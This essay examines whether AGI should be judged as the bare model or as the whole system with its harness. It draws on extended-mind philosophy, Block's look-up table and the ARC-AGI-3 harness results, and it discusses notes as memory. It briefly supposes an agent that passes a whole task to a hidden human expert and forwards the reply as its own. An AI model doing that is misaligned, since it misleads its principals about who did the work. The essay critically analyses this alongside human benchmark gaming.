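Clark and Chalmers think a calculator would count as part of a person's thinking if the person always carried it, because what matters is reliable access. They hold this view despite some sympathy for the idea that real thinking uses only the resources a person always has, whatever the surroundings offer. Access need not be perfect, since the brain is also unreliable at times, such as when a person is drunk. By this standard, a tool that ships with a product has a good claim to be part of the system, unlike one that evaluators attach for a single test.

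Adams and Aizawa open their reply, *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, with a joke that a pencil thought 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse defenders of the extended mind of inferring that an object is part of a thinker's thinking because it interacts closely with the thinker, which they call the "coupling-constitution fallacy". Neurons, for example, drive the muscles they connect to but are not part of those muscles. Adams and Aizawa argue that we need a theory of what makes a process cognitive. They propose that such a process must involve states with a meaning of their own, unlike a stop sign, which means "stop" only by social convention. They admit that psychology has no well-established theory on this point.

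The objection works against anyone who argues from coupling alone. The argument about Otto also relies on what the notebook does for him, which is why a rock that he always carried would not qualify. Some of the evidence on the other side is out of date. Computers now use language, recognize faces and drive, which Adams and Aizawa cited as things only brains could do when they argued that brains process information differently from consumer electronics. Their criterion also gives little support for judging the weights alone. If a model's internal states mean only what people take them to mean, then neither the model nor the harness thinks, and it makes no difference whether we judge the model or the whole system.

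Performance-based definitions of AGI require only that the system gets the work done, whether or not the notebook is part of a mind. They still need a way to exclude people from the system, and the extended mind thesis does not provide one. Clark and Chalmers allow that a person's secretary, accountant or spouse could hold some of that person's beliefs. By the same reasoning, a human expert consulted through the harness could be as much a part of the system as its notes are, and the system would then not be wholly artificial.

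### Borrowed intelligence

The main argument against judging the whole system is that the system's apparent intelligence may come from the people who built the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that engineers can raise a system's score by writing instructions into the harness, or even by choosing which tools it offers, without making the system better at anything else. To demonstrate the problem, ARC Prize released a "harness" that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying the moves of human players.

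*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes the extreme case, and the look-up table that Maudlin raised against Chen and colleagues is a version of it. A typist can produce only so much text in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour typed conversations is finite, though enormous. Suppose programmers list every such conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. Each time a judge types a line, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and replies with the next line. The machine would pass any one-hour test of conversation, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since any clever pun it made would be one that a programmer had thought of.

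Block argues that a machine's intelligence is its own if its makers gave it general ways of learning and solving problems, just as a child's intelligence does not belong to the parents. So the fact that engineers made the language model does not by itself make its intelligence theirs. The table is different because somebody worked out each reply in advance, and a performance is weaker evidence of the performer's intelligence the more it echoes someone else's. A two-way radio also produces sensible replies, but only because a person at the other end hears the questions. In another of Block's examples, a man named Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and looks like a genius until we learn that he is copying each one's moves against the other.

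Block's argument counts against canned answers whether they are in the weights or the harness, so it favors the bare model only if the weights contain fewer of them. Developers can prepare the weights for a particular test just as they can prepare a harness, and *ARC-AGI-3* treats training on large numbers of similar puzzles as the same kind of overfitting as writing strategies by hand. As some evidence of such preparation, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number for each color in its reasoning while solving puzzles from an earlier version of the benchmark, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the numbering.

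*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) also looks at how a result is produced, and proposes one criterion for people and machines. The criterion includes, for example, whether failed attempts shape the final output and whether earlier work changes how later work is done. When a coding agent runs its program, reads the errors and edits the code, its failed attempts do shape the output. But the agent needs a harness to run the program, so a criterion based on process can be easier for the whole system to meet than for the weights alone.

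### Which tools should count

Three rules might separate legitimate tools from borrowed intelligence. The tool must be general-purpose, the model must choose or build it, or the people in the comparison must have it as well. The table applies them to five cases. (A shell is a program through which the model can run any command on a computer.)

| Added to the model | General-purpose? | Does the model choose or build it? | Could the people have it too? | Who works out the answer? |
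|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Only for arithmetic | Yes | Yes | The model decides what to calculate |
| Shell and web browser | Yes | Yes | Yes | The model, unless the answer is online |
| Hand-written strategy for one game | No | No | Yes, as written advice | Largely the strategy's author |
| Block's look-up table | Yes, for any conversation | No | Yes, but the test would then measure nothing | The programmers, in advance |
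| "Tool" that forwards questions to a human expert | Yes | Yes | Yes | The expert, during the test |

Requiring tools to be general-purpose would exclude the game strategy, but it would allow the look-up table, which covers every conversation, and the human expert, who is about as general-purpose as a tool can be. The requirement is also sometimes too strict, because it would exclude accounting software, which does one kind of work, though using it doesn't make someone a worse bookkeeper. It would be better to ask whether the tool's makers designed it with the test tasks in mind.

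The rule that the model must choose or build the tool rests on a good idea, because choosing the right tool takes intelligence and building one often takes more. When GPT-6 Astra wrote software libraries in the middle of unfamiliar games, that counted in its favor, even if a library was useful in only one game. So a strategy for a single game is fine if the model devised it. But the model does not choose which tools it receives or how its harness compacts the history, just as a new employee does not choose the office filing system. The rule also permits help from a human expert, since the model can decide to ask one, or even hire one if it has a browser and a payment card.

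Giving the human participants the same tools cancels a tool's effect without excluding the tool. If both sides have the look-up table, both get full marks, and the testers learn that the table produced the scores. Burnell and colleagues treat equal access as a minimum that is not always enough. In their example, a test of historical knowledge that allows web search measures skill at searching, even if both sides can search. A second problem arises when the participants' tools include the model being tested, or one much like it. The system then has to match a person assisted by that model, and the standard rises with every new release. *TasteVal* avoids both problems by giving both sides the same help with everything except the skill being tested.

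None of the three rules excludes the hidden human, so we need another: nobody may supply the answer before or during the test. The Levels of AGI grid already implies something like this, since it lists services that pass tasks to human workers under "No AI". But the rule must allow ordinary delegation. If the agent looking for a venue emails a caterer to ask about allergies, it is doing what any good assistant would do. If it sends the manager's whole request to a freelance event planner and forwards the reply, the planner has done the job.

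A reasonable policy is to count the tools a competent person would have for the same work and anything the model makes for itself. We should exclude help that people prepared for the particular test, as well as answers they supply during it, because those people are doing part of the work. Under this policy, we would judge the model together with a general-purpose harness for office work or programming, but without a hand-written strategy for one game.

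### Harnesses that nobody has built

Some people who claim that AGI has arrived are relying on a harness that does not exist. *AGI is Here*, an online post from February 2026, concedes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, released about two weeks earlier, cannot make a peanut butter sandwich, but attributes this more to their harnesses than to the models themselves. One commenter prefers to call AGI "latent", meaning that no existing model deserves the name, but engineers could build a good enough imitation of AGI by putting a sufficiently advanced harness around current models. Another thinks that the models' raw intelligence is sufficient, and that a sophisticated scaffold could probably approximate the coherence over long periods and continual learning that they lack.

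Todd rejects this argument for two reasons. He thinks that some of the gaps are in raw skills, and that even if they were not, finding the right scaffolding is a big part of the challenge, so if nobody has built it, we do not yet have AGI. The second reason follows naturally from judging whole systems. Someone who gives a system credit for what its harness adds cannot also give it credit for what a better harness would add if it existed.

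The argument has less force when the model can build the missing part itself. A person who needs a checklist and writes one has not shown a lack of intelligence, and much the same is true of a model that can write its own harness on request. If building the missing part would take a team of engineers a year, Todd is right to withhold the term AGI, and the engineers will deserve some of the credit for the finished system.

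We can partly test whether a gap is in the model or the harness by keeping the weights fixed and changing everything else. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on puzzle games nearly tripled this way, so much of its shortfall came from the harness. A weakness that persists in every harness anyone tries is more likely to be a skill the model lacks. This evidence is never conclusive, because someone may still develop a better harness.

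The comments on *AGI is Here* also contain a real case of the hidden human. One commenter, who was struggling to get a model to extract and reformat sections of books, suggests that what others call AGI is really a model with a patient user piloting it. In the same discussion, a programmer who is impressed by the models admits to bridging gaps for them a lot, and another commenter describes giving a model several hundred lines of standing instructions. The instructions are not much of a problem, since new employees get handbooks too. But a system that depends on its user to bridge gaps is not yet doing the job by itself.

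### How techniques move into the model

Another drawback of judging the weights alone is that developers keep moving abilities into them. In 2022 researchers reported that language models reason better if the prompt leads them to write out intermediate steps before they answer, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The model can then use the written steps as it generates later tokens. At first, a user or a piece of software outside the model had to request the steps. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI then developed the idea internally under the names Q* and Strawberry, and eventually released it as o1, a model that reasons step by step without a special prompt.

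ARC Prize generally distrusts outside help, but *ARC-AGI-3* credits chain-of-thought reasoning with the first signs of fluid intelligence in systems based on language models. An evaluator who dismissed chain-of-thought prompting as a crutch in 2022 would have been right that models still needed it, but would have dismissed the technique behind the next big advance. The paper predicts that other general ideas will also move from independent researchers' harnesses to the developers' own harnesses and finally into models. Developers are unlikely to have a good reason to adopt strategies for a single game in this way, which is another reason to treat those strategies differently.

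Outsiders often cannot tell the model apart from the system around it. ARC Prize gives models no tools in its official tests, but it acknowledges that a developer could be running its own tools behind the interface testers use. A published score for a model "without tools" may therefore reflect a system that includes them.

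## How much the harness changes the result: the ARC-AGI-3 experiments

Several groups have run the same model in different harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's benchmark of puzzle games. Because the model's weights stay fixed, these comparisons are the most direct evidence of how much a harness contributes. The effect is large, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. But the published scores also cover different sets of games and use different reasoning settings, and some of the most widely quoted comparisons do not isolate the harness's effect.

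### Games without instructions

Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The player can press one of a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes do not help. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to find out what the keys do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can block each other. Each game's first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

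ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models. This requires sending the games to the developers' servers, under agreements that the developers will not keep the data. The last 55 are for ARC Prize's annual competition, and very few people have access to them.

ARC Prize has contradicted itself on whether the public games are harder than the non-public ones. The April 2026 version of *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as materially easier than the private ones. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now describes them as harder than the semi-private ones, and expects scores on those two sets to be within 15 percentage points of each other. Either way, a score on one set is a poor substitute for a score on another.

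To find out how well people do, ARC Prize paid members of the public in San Francisco to play for 90 minutes, with one attempt at each game. A game qualified for the benchmark if at least two of the ten or so people who tried it completed every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this threshold. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, across the 25 public games. All ten people who tried the game R11L finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished BP35. OpenAI estimates from the logs of these attempts that the average tester scored 48%, which contradicts Alberto's claim in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%.

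### How the score works

The score rewards finishing levels in few moves. For each completed level, it compares the AI's number of moves, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

If the baseline is 10 moves and the AI takes 20, the ratio is one half, which is squared to give the AI a quarter of the credit. An AI that takes about 41% more moves than the baseline loses half the credit. Squaring the ratio penalizes systems that get through a level by trying everything.

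ARC Prize sets each level's baseline at the median number of moves among the people who completed it, or the higher of the middle two if there is an even number of people. At launch it used the second-best player's number, as The Decoder reported. ARC Prize changed this in April 2026 because one lucky run could set an unreasonable standard. It also raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%. Together, the two changes added about half a percentage point to scores.

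The formula printed in the paper caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which allows a level score of about 1.32. However, the surrounding text and ARC Prize's scoring documentation both give 1.15 as the maximum level score. The difference affects only levels on which the AI beats the baseline.

Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15. An AI that matches the baseline on the first four levels and takes twice as many moves on the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) / 15, which is 75%. If it never completes the fifth level, it scores 10/15, about 67%, and using fewer moves on the earlier levels can't raise that score. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

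The forum writer momom2 calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the measure to get the result. momom2 objects that the baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level and that the cap hides superhuman play. Both points are correct, and the first matters for judging AGI because 100% represents a typical successful player, not a typical player. But momom2 goes too far in saying that the score is close to a yes-or-no test of matching the best human, because the baseline is the median successful player and slower play still earns partial credit.

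### One game solved and another untouched

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the semi-private set with 0.5%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 with 0.1%. The models had no tools. In five short sentences of instructions, ARC Prize told them that they were playing a game and should try to win, and explained how to submit moves.

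The ARC Prize Foundation already knew that a better harness could produce much higher scores. A team at Duke University had built one that let the model write Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. A plain record of the games soon fills the context window, because every frame contains 4,096 cells. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the Duke harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

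*ARC-AGI-3* concludes from the TR87 result that the model could read the grids and send valid moves, so the format of the test did not hold it back. It also concludes from the BP35 result that success with an engineered harness on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

The second conclusion is weaker than it looks, because two games cannot show whether the harness was too specialized or BP35 was too difficult for the model. According to the paper, the researchers built their harnesses around three other games and had no access to the rest of the public set. TR87 was therefore unfamiliar too, yet the harness carried over to it. BP35 may be harder, since it had the lowest completion rate of any public game among people, while half of those who tried TR87 finished it.

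ARC Prize has better reasons for preferring a minimal harness. Besides objecting to hand-built strategies, it wants to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the people it tests have no preparation or tools. Its testing policy also bans web search, which could leak the semi-private games.

### OpenAI's two settings

Scores stayed very low through the spring. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize analyzed 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, about twenty times GPT-5.5's score. The result still puzzled OpenAI because it was low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game.

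OpenAI looked through Sol's attempts and found two problems with ARC Prize's harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving Sol with a list of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest part, so Sol lost its early discoveries about how the game worked.

OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products, compaction and retaining the model's private reasoning from move to move. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens, because it no longer had to work out the game again on every turn. The new score was within ten points of OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester on the same games.

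OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two settings, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% from this experiment with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had scored in ARC Prize's official test. The comparison is misleading because Sol's figure came from the public games in OpenAI's preferred harness, while official scores come from the semi-private set.

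I find OpenAI's complaint persuasive. ARC Prize's policy is to test people and machines in the same way, but its harness wiped the model's plans between turns, while a person playing one of these games remembers her plans and why she made her last move. The harness does measure how well a model can keep going on the notes it writes for itself, but a model could be bad at this and still learn new games quickly when it is allowed to remember its own thoughts.

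Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder, he considered general-purpose settings fair if every customer can use them, but not harnesses that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He acknowledged that different companies would then be using different settings, and considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. There was also some dispute over whether the official tests had been equal, because ARC Prize may have used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

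### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it both ways on the semi-private games. It now calls its own minimal harness the Standard harness. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own features for managing context, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it replies:

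| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

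Reasoning effort hardly affected scores in the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher there than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Keeping the history also saved money and time. On the games Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

The bottom row is the most informative. Astra did no private reasoning there, so it had little or none to retain, yet it still gained 61 points from the adapter. Most of that gain therefore probably came from how the adapter handled the game's history. This is only an inference from one row, and retained reasoning may matter more when the model does a lot of it.

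Astra also did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning, which is odd. This is possibly because the Standard harness carries forward the model's visible replies but not its hidden thoughts. A model that cannot think privately may do more of its thinking in the reply, where it can read it on the next turn. ARC Prize does not discuss the anomaly, which may be partly chance, since the foundation publishes single runs rather than averages. The difference between 98.6% and 99.9% could also be chance for the same reason.

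TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave a score of 98.6%, and the published version gave 99.99%. After OpenAI revised several published scores, two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, accused it of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI gained about one point by choosing the best reasoning setting and far more by choosing the harness. ARC Prize published both sets of results on the same day.

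TNW points out that the Provider Adapter uses documented features that any developer can call. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as proprietary software that rival developers cannot use, which would be a serious objection if true but seems to be mistaken. ARC Prize has since run one of Google's models with an adapter as well. The adapter should count as part of the system under the policy suggested earlier, which counts general-purpose tools and excludes help prepared for a particular test.

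At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra also needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By this measure, it learned the games at least as fast as people do. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even after it could finish the games.

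The best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The score doesn't reflect this difference because it counts only moves, not the computation between them.

### When the model can write code

ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a research harness that gives the model a code interpreter, which the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter do not. Astra built its own tools for each game, including programs to read the board, predict the effect of a move and search for a route. In TU93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program called maze_solver.py. It added a second program when it met enemies it had to fight, and a third for moving patrols. A fourth compared Astra's predictions with what happened in the game, so that Astra could notice when it had the rules wrong.

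This is impressive, since nobody had told Astra what kind of game it was playing. But the people in the human tests had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A fair comparison would need human players who could also write programs, because most people would get little out of a code interpreter.

Code tools have also raised a weaker model's score to about 100%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5, which had officially scored 30.16%, completed every level in a harness based on PRO-LONG. The harness saves the current board and a log of all earlier moves as files. Opus 5 can search the log and write and run scripts before it submits a list of moves. The harness then plays the moves, records the results and calls the model again. Opus 5 wrote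 734 scripts over 25 games. NVIDIA reached 100% with the same model in its own harness, AVO.

The jump from 30% to 99.95% does not reliably measure what the harness added. Strands Agents, the maker of an open-source toolkit for building agents, ran the test itself and does not mention any verification by ARC Prize. The test used 25 games, the same number as in the public set. The 30.16% is an official score, so it comes from the semi-private set. Developers can study the public games in advance, and recordings of people playing them are freely available.

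Strands Agents calls this the same minimal harness that its customers use. That may be true of the toolkit, but the code it published around the toolkit tells the model the exact format for moves in ARC-AGI-3 and loads tools written for PRO-LONG. A strict reading of Chollet's rule would exclude the harness because it contains knowledge of the benchmark's format. I would be more lenient, because the published code explains how to submit a move but contains no strategy for any particular game, and the model itself wrote the scripts that did the hard work.

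The harnesses differ mainly in what the model can still use when it makes its next move:

| Harness | What it keeps | What it discards | Code tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's Standard harness | Recent moves and the model's visible notes | Private reasoning; the oldest history once it is too long | No |
| Provider Adapter, as used for Astra | Private reasoning and the history, summarized when long | Details lost in the summary | No |
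| Strands Agents' harness | The current board and a full log, in files | Most of the conversation; the code starts a new agent for each round of planning | Yes |

Opus 5's result suggests that a model can do without its earlier private reasoning if it has a complete record of the game and a way to search it.

### Separating the model from the harness

After Astra's release, many news reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that it did too. The two scores come from different harnesses as well as different models. Sol's came from the Standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%.

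The main results show which comparisons are fair:

| Model | Harness | Games | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Retained reasoning and compaction | Public | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, max effort | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6 Astra, max effort | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 98.6% | ARC Prize |
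| Claude Opus 5 | Official test | Semi-private | 30.2% | ARC Prize |
| Claude Opus 5 | Strands Agents' | 25 games, apparently the public set | 99.95% | Strands Agents |

Replacing Sol with Astra in the Standard harness added 55 points. Moving Astra from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter at the same reasoning effort added 36 points. Astra had only 37 points left to gain, so these results don't show that the model matters one and a half times as much as the harness. At low effort, Astra scored 17.5% in the Standard harness, and the adapter added 80 points.

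Sol's score in the Provider Adapter on the semi-private games is missing, and the nearest substitute is its 38.3% on the public ones. If Sol would do about as well on the semi-private set, Astra in the worse harness beats Sol in the better one, and the new model contributed more than the new harness. Opus 5's result suggests that the harness can matter more, since one with code tools apparently raised its score almost to the maximum without any change to its weights. These findings are compatible because better weights help a model cope with a poor harness, and a good enough harness lets a weaker model reach the test's maximum score.

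A full experiment would run every model in every harness on the same unseen games. It would switch retained reasoning and compaction on separately, and repeat each run several times to show how much scores vary by chance. It would also need harder games, because we cannot rank two systems that both score 100%. Ideally, some human players would have notepads and code interpreters too.

This would cost about $1.2 million, because testing three models in four combinations of the two settings, five times each, takes 60 runs at $20,000 per run. ARC Prize's current policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, and all twelve of Astra's runs exceeded that. Some combinations are also impossible, because a harness that passes along OpenAI's hidden reasoning can't do that with Claude. A harness like PRO-LONG, which keeps its records in ordinary files, would be easier to test with models from every company.

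### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

ARC Prize's paper defines beating ARC-AGI-3 as matching human efficiency on games the system has never seen, averaged over the private sets. Astra did this on the semi-private games in the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because it had said at launch that a top score would not prove AGI and because the games are a narrow sample of what people can learn. Their rules are fixed, each has a definite goal, and the same move always has the same effect, which is rarely true outside a game. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW.

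The foundation's definition of AGI covers any skill that a human can acquire, and 55 puzzle games are not enough to show that a system meets it. Critics could reasonably accuse the foundation of moving the goalposts, since it also says that its leaderboard is meant to show the public how close models are to human-level intelligence. The result does undermine the older argument that these systems cannot learn anything far from their training data, since Astra can do so, at least in short, rule-governed games.

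ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and no model has managed this so far. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the results that the foundation released on December 4:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | No score reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

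GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by about 20 points in the Standard harness but by only 2.5 with adapters. The adapters bring both models close to the maximum score, so the benchmark is no longer a good measure of which one learns faster when its memory works properly.

Tufa Labs won the foundation's competition for open-source systems with 72.56%, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra scored in the Standard harness, though the competition uses different games. Competitors may build a system for ARC-AGI-3 alone, and a high score would not show that such a system is generally intelligent. The same score is better evidence of general intelligence when it comes from a model that can also write contracts and prove theorems.

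Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It is meant to test whether a system can come up with new ideas, which the current games do not require.

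## Whether notes, retrieval and summaries count as memory and learning

GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but playing the game does not change its weights. Anything that looks like learning in a deployed model is a harness saving text and showing it to the same network again. On one view, this alone rules out such a system as AGI, because a general intelligence would learn from its work rather than only take notes.

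Other definitions of learning are broad enough to include notes. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, represents learning as an update:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the harness retains, e is the latest experience, and U is the process that turns the old weights and records into new ones. If the weights are frozen, all the learning has to happen in s. In effect, the objection is that changes in s do not count as learning, even if they improve the agent's later work.

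### What a harness can supply

"Memory" can mean a longer working memory, a searchable store of facts, or skills that improve with practice. An office assistant needs working memory to follow this morning's instructions in the afternoon, and a store of facts to look up last year's caterer. If she checks every quote for a hidden service charge because she missed one in March, she has learned a skill.

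Claude Code and Codex extend working memory through compaction. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites research by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the facts. Larger context windows would postpone the problem, but *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) predicts that they will hit a bottleneck on long tasks.

A searchable store keeps material outside the context window until the agent needs it. Mem0, for example, extracts memories automatically as an agent works. The version tested in *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) retrieved the ten most relevant memories at each step. These stores tend to get worse as they grow. According to *Continual Learning in Transition*, out-of-date documents come to dominate the search results. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) reports that unrestricted growth harms performance because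 errors spread through the store.

To improve with practice, an agent has to extract a rule from one job and apply it to another. Spark, a memory service from Tablan and colleagues' company, has the agent write down a rule after each job, in the form "when this happens, do that". *Continual Learning Exam* describes Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork as having predefined workflows for memories and skills that give the agent some choice over what to keep. But *From Storage to Experience* finds that most agents' memories are still records of particular episodes, tied to specific tasks.

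### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage, although it had a large context window and could search the web. They call workarounds in which a strong ability makes up for a missing one "capability contortions", and they warn that these can create a "brittle illusion of general capability".

Hendrycks and colleagues' main example is the long context window. Engineers load entire codebases into it because the model cannot store what it learned about them last time. This takes a lot of computation and can overload the model's attention, and they argue that it fails for work that builds up context over days or weeks.

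They similarly argue that search reduces false statements but hides the model's failure to recall facts already in its weights. More seriously, it hides the lack of any lasting, updatable record of the model's own experience, a lack they compare to amnesia. A system that scored zero for storage could still reach 90% on their scale, but it would have to relearn its context in every interaction.

However, they suggest that long-term memory might take the form of a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that engineers train without changing the original ones. Engineers can detach or copy an adapter, much like a file of notes. If an adapter would count as memory, the objection to notes cannot just be that they are separate from the model. It has to be that notes work less well as memory, which experiments can test.

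### Tests for telling extension from disguise

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) calls a support "compensatory" if it extends an ability the system has, and "contorted" if it stands in for one that is missing. Nobody thinks that notebooks and calculators make people "fake smart", he argues, because human tool use persists from one session to the next, transfers to new contexts, and survives breakage. A person who loses a calculator works more slowly but can still work. He applies the same three tests to AI systems.

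To test for breakage, evaluators give the system the same tasks with its supports intact, then damaged, then removed. They might corrupt 30% of a database or cut the context window to a fifth of its size. The support is compensatory if the score falls by less than 20 percentage points at each step and the system keeps roughly the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses. It is contorted if damage alone lowers the score by more than 30 points, or if removing the support makes performance collapse almost completely. Reynolds illustrates this with two invented systems that both start at 80% on a retrieval test. One falls to 45% when its support is damaged and 20% when it is removed, while the other falls to 70% and then 65%.

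To test for persistence, evaluators teach the system something, check that it has learned it, and test it again after one, three and seven days. Each later test takes place in a fresh session without tools or any earlier context. The durable-learning score is the average of this quantity over all items and delays:

min(1, score after the delay / score just after teaching)

This formula can give credit for learning that did not last, because it ignores what the system could do before the lesson. Suppose a system answers 40% of the questions on a topic correctly before the lesson, 80% just after it and 40% a week later. It has kept none of the improvement, but its durable-learning score is 0.5. A better formula would compare the improvement that remains with the original improvement.

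The ban on tools is a bigger problem. A frozen model in a new session without its notes is the same as it was before the lesson, so it cannot show durable learning, however good its harness is. The ban makes sense for Reynolds's stated purpose of evaluating a single model instance. But as a test of the whole system, it assumes that notes don't count as learning, which is the point in dispute.

### A month of bookkeeping

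Suppose a small firm has an agent keep its books for a month. The agent writes lessons to a file, which the harness loads at the start of every session. For example, it records that the landlord's invoice combines rent and electricity and needs splitting, and that it should check for a duplicate invoice number before paying any supplier. The agent files 55% of invoices correctly on the first day and 90% on the last.

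The lessons last as long as the file does. At the start of the next month, the agent splits the landlord's invoice without a reminder. In Reynolds's version of the test, which removes the file, the agent would drop back to 55%.

Whether a lesson should transfer depends on its content. The duplicate check should help with new suppliers and with another firm's books. The rule about electricity applies to only one landlord, and an agent that split every landlord's invoice would do worse than if it had not remembered the rule. Agents can transfer too little or too much. *LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing agents with memory struggle to carry experience into new environments. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) warns that when all tasks share one memory, a rule from one kind of task can end up in the prompts for another.

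The breakage test gives a strange result, because the file's classification depends on how much the agent learned. If the lessons are equally useful and someone deletes 30% of the file, the agent loses about 30% of its 35-point improvement and falls to roughly 80%. Deleting the rest brings it down to 55%. The two drops are about 10 and 25 points, so by Reynolds's thresholds the file is neither compensatory nor clearly contorted. But if the agent had learned less and reached only 70% by the end of the month, the drops would be about 5 and 10 points, and the file would pass as compensatory.

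Deleting all of an agent's notes favors agents that learned less, because performance falls by exactly as much as the notes had improved it. A human bookkeeper would do no better if testers erased her memory of the month. Damaging only some of the notes is a fairer test, especially if testers also check whether the agent notices the gaps and asks for help.

Transfer to new cases is the most informative test here, because only success on new cases shows that the agent extracted a rule. A plain list of past corrections would also persist, and it would degrade gradually as entries disappeared.

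### Brockman's scratchpad and the diary

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks it doesn't matter where the memory is located. He discussed this in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published the day after OpenAI announced Astra in September 2026. The interviewer asked whether agents that write things down are the end state, or whether AGI requires a model that learns continuously.

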